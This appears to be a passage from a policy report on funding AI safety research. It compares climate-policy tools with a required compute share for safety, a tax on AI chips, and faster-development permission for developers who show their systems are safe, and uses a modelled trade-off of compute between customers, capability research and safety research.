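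Either policy can therefore prevent the disaster, but combining them costs less. A tax high enough to redirect research on its own makes today's energy more expensive than its pollution justifies, while a subsidy alone doesn't change the price of today's pollution. There is good evidence that energy prices influence research. In *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, Aghion and several colleagues studied car patents across 80 countries and found that companies developed more clean technology and less dirty technology when fuel cost more.

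The argument for a subsidy is weaker if inventors can collect most of the value of their work. Dechezleprêtre and Hémous note that a carbon tax may be enough where patents are permanent and inventions do not build on one another. AI safety looks like the opposite case, since researchers publish many of their methods and other developers can adopt them for free.

The parallel with AI fails mainly because safety research is not a substitute for capable AI. A solar panel can replace a coal plant, but a method for monitoring an AI system is more like a filter on the plant's chimney. In the climate model, temporary policies are enough if clean technology can easily replace dirty technology, but only an end to economic growth prevents disaster if the two technologies need each other. With the example's value of β, easy replacement requires ε to be above 1.5, and most estimates for energy are between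 2 and 3 or higher.

Neither result applies directly to AI. The basic climate model assumes that each unit of dirty technology always pollutes the same amount, but safety research aims to make AI less dangerous at each level of capability. It also assumes that work on clean technology never improves dirty technology, whereas safety research often makes AI more capable.

Temporary support may also be insufficient for AI. Once solar power is cheap enough, companies improve it for profit and the government can end the subsidy. Research on preventing an AI takeover has no similar market, so a government might have to pay for it for as long as AI kept advancing. Solar power is a better comparison for alternative AI designs whose reasoning people can easily inspect. If such a design became as useful as the dominant one, customers could switch to it, and temporary support might be enough.

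### Taking compute from customers or from research

A developer that gives more compute to safety research has to take it from something else. Gan models this choice for a single company during an 18-month takeoff like the one in the model of three racing companies. By default, the company uses 50 per cent of its compute for capability research, 5 per cent for safety research and 45 per cent to serve customers. Its total compute doubles every six months.

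The extra compute for safety can come from customers without delaying new capabilities, but taking it from capability research would delay them. Halving the research share, for example, would delay the end of the period by about four months. Safety researchers would have more time before each advance, but people would also face the dangers of each level of AI for longer.

Gan compares the two options by how much service customers lose. Either option can cost them something, because slower research delays better models. The value of the service rises with the square root of the compute behind it, so a cut in the customers' share from 45 per cent to i costs them

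1 − √(i/45%)

of that value. Half of what the company learns about safety requires no dedicated compute, since it can learn from models already in use. The other half rises with the square root of the safety share s, so the speed of learning compared with the start is

½ + ½√(s/5%).

In the main case, customers may lose 11.5 per cent of the value they would have received during the 18 months, or about two months' worth. This loss is enough to raise the safety share to 14.8 per cent for the whole period, which speeds up learning by 36 per cent and lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 58 per cent.

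Doing more of the safety work early lowers the chance to 51 per cent for the same loss of service. The company initially uses more than a third of its compute for safety research and reduces that share to 5 per cent by the time AI is halfway to the end point. Early research makes every later stage less dangerous, and customers lose less at the start because the company has fewer chips and weaker models then.

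If the company is also allowed to slow capability research, the best plan Gan tested lowers the risk by at most another 0.91 percentage points. The limit becomes much more valuable when customers can give up more. The table shows the chance of catastrophe under the best plan found for each case.

| Source of the extra safety compute | Customers lose 11.5% | Customers lose 34.5% | Customers lose 69.1% |
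|---|---|---|---|
| Customers only | 51.0% | 36.0% | 30.0% |
| Both, if customers can use all the freed chips when the period ends | 51.0% | 33.9% | 21.1% |
| Both, if customers cannot use the freed chips | 50.1% | 28.2% | 14.5% |

The last two rows differ because the company no longer needs capability research when the period ends. If its research chips can then serve customers, the customers' share rises from 45 to 95 per cent, so customers lose a lot from any delay. If the chips are unsuitable, customers lose much less.

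Under the constant plan, taking one more point of compute from capability research reduces the danger by 25 per cent more than taking it from customers. If customers can use all the freed chips, taking it from research also reduces their service by 68 per cent more, so taking compute from customers loses less service for the same reduction in danger. If they can't use the freed chips, taking it from research reduces their service by 6 per cent less, so some compute should come from research too. The choice depends on whether customers could use more than 63.5 per cent of the company's compute at the end of the period.

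All these probabilities are assumptions of a scenario. The initial risk of 75 per cent comes from the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause would lower that risk to 40 per cent. The plan that takes early compute from customers would lower an initial risk of 25 per cent to 14 per cent, and an initial risk of 10 per cent to about 5 per cent. The choice between taking compute from customers and taking it from capability research stays the same, because scaling the risk affects both options equally.

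The productivity of safety research matters more. If a 12-month pause lowered the risk from 75 per cent to only 50 per cent, the same plan would leave a 58 per cent risk instead of 51 per cent. Gan also assumes that the danger ends with the 18-month period. In a variant where it continues, a plan with constant shares leaves a 99 per cent chance of catastrophe.

### What reverses the answer

In the main case, with chips that customers can use, the extra safety compute should come from customers. It should come from capability research if that research starts with more than 64 per cent of the company's compute, rather than the main case's 50 per cent, because taking one percentage point from a larger research budget causes less delay.

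Anthropic may already be past that level. According to its accounts, at most 27 per cent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to serving paying customers, so at least 73 per cent went elsewhere. Gan concludes from those figures that a company like this should slow capability research rather than take more from customers "who are already rationed". But the 73 per cent includes free users and the company's internal use of its models, so the research share could still be below 64 per cent. In 2025, the share not spent on paying customers was at least 62 per cent, just below 64 per cent.

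The answer also reverses if:

- the government is willing to let customers lose more than about 30 per cent of the value of their service
- nine-tenths of safety learning requires no dedicated compute, so that extra chips add little but extra time helps a lot
- the value of additional service falls much faster than Gan assumes, which makes each further cut more painful for customers

If safety research is only a tenth as productive as Gan assumes, the result reverses. Customers should then provide the compute even if they can't use the freed chips later, because a slowdown would mostly expose people to dangerous systems for longer.

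Spillovers are the hardest problem for a government that has to set the shares in advance. In Gan's tests, if safety research does not advance capabilities, a government that doesn't know how productive the research will be loses at most 0.15 percentage points compared with the best constant plan. If the research might advance capabilities, the loss can reach 5.9 points. On these figures, a government should find out how much safety research speeds up AI before it tries to measure exactly how productive that research is.

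The model has only one company and no rival that reacts. It also measures losses in service, not money, so it doesn't show whether customers would pay through higher prices or the company through lower profits.

### A required share for safety research

The simplest way to combine the policies is to require companies to devote a minimum share of their compute to safety research, such as the AI Futures Project's figure of 25 per cent. Companies would pay for the research directly, and the government would pay only for enforcement. Companies could also meet the requirement by donating compute to outside safety organisations, which would help researchers who lack the compute to pursue their ideas.

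In Gan's model, raising safety's share of compute from 5 to 25 per cent makes learning 62 per cent faster, wherever the compute comes from. If it comes from customers, they lose about a quarter of the value of their service during the period, and development doesn't slow down. If it comes from capability research, the period ends three months later. A law that sets only the safety minimum lets the company choose the source, and a company racing its rivals will probably choose to cut service.

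The rule's main weakness is that it counts chips instead of results. A company can meet it by running large experiments of little value, especially if it has too few safety researchers to design better ones. Publication makes this waste visible but doesn't make the experiments useful.

As an alternative to publication, the AI Futures Project suggests that auditors verify the purpose of the work and estimate how much it would improve the company's models. The government would then adjust the minimum to allow for the spillover. This would let companies keep valuable methods secret, but it would require the difficult judgements that publication avoids.

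### A tax on AI chips

A tax on AI chips could discourage rapid development and fund safety research, with chip buyers paying for both. Jones ends his paper on safety spending by asking whether governments should introduce such a tax. In principle, it resembles the climate policy of taxing pollution and subsidising clean technology.

Even a low tax could raise a lot of money. Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, according to the accounts that Gan cites. A 5 per cent tax on that spending would raise $278 million a quarter, or about $1.1 billion a year, from one company. That is more than half of what all the foundations in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* expected to give in 2026. A 0.4 per cent tax would cover the $84 million a year that IFP wants for the government's AI testing body.

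The same tax would hardly slow development. If Anthropic kept spending the same amount, a 5 per cent tax would leave it with about 5 per cent less compute. Its spending doubles every six months, so it would reach any given amount of compute later by

6 × log₂(1.05) = 0.42 months,

or about 13 days. To delay it by six months, the tax would have to double the price of compute.

The tax's main weakness is that the best rate for raising money is different from the best rate for limiting development. A low tax would pay for research but do little to limit development. A very high tax might slow companies down, but it would also make AI more expensive for hospitals and safety researchers. The government could exempt chips used for safety research, but tax officials would then have to check how companies used them.

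Companies could also avoid a national tax by training their models abroad. Faivre and Cen list this among the common problems of AI taxes, along with uncertainty about who pays, since a developer may pass the cost on to customers or accept a lower profit. Faivre and Cen see taxes as a complement to other rules, partly because the revenue could pay for the inspectors those rules need. The American proposals for AI taxes that they describe have other aims, such as helping workers or giving the public a stake in AI companies.

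Some economists and AI researchers would tax the use of AI instead of the chips. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), a paper about the economic risks of automation, proposes a surcharge on each token that companies sell. A government could collect it where customers use the model, even if the data centre is in another country. However, a token tax is poorly suited to slowing AI development, because it makes serving customers less profitable but leaves internal capability research untaxed. A company might respond by moving chips from serving customers to research.

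A tax could instead depend on how a company behaves. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of the model by Jensen and colleagues, argues that changing the price of compute is not a promising way to improve safety on its own, and suggests that a discount for developers who pass a safety audit would probably work much better. A government could charge every developer the chip tax and refund it to those who pass. The refund would reward safety directly, but how reliably it did so would depend on the audit.

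### Permission to go faster

The third design rewards safety with permission to move faster. A government sets a strict limit and loosens it for a developer that can show its systems are safe. The AI Futures Project's ceiling on assessed risk works this way, since a company may go ahead with its next model only once it has a strong case that the model is safe.

For a company in a race, this permission could be worth far more than any likely grant. The 25 per cent tax credit described earlier saves a company $10 million on a $40 million safety project. If releasing a model a month early would bring in $500 million, permission is worth 50 times as much as the credit. The government would pay only for the assessments, and the public would get useful AI sooner when the danger really is low.

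The reward exposes the public to added risk, however, because a company can use part of each safety improvement to go faster. Suppose the monthly danger rises with the square of development speed, and a company runs the maximum risk of 1 per cent a month. Over the 18 months it needs to reach its goal, the total risk is about 17 per cent. Researchers then find a method that halves the danger at every speed.

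| What the company does with the safer method | Time needed | Monthly risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its old speed | 18 months | 0.5% | 9% |
| Speeds up until it reaches the ceiling again | 13 months | 1% | 12% |

The company is still safer than before, but it has given up about two-fifths of the possible improvement to finish five months earlier. A government could prevent this by lowering the ceiling as methods improve, but doing so would also shrink the reward for finding better methods.

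As with any ceiling on assessed risk, the main weakness is that nobody can check the estimates and companies would put pressure on the assessors. The AI Futures Project warns that a badly run system could crowd out rules that are harder to game, such as a fixed cap on compute. A government could reduce that danger by keeping a fixed cap and granting only a limited increase for a safety case.

Monthly permission also encourages companies to focus on lowering their assessed risk for the next month. They might improve monitoring and security but neglect years-long research into making much more powerful systems safe. Grants would still have to pay for that research, because it wouldn't be finished in time to help any developer win permission for its next model.
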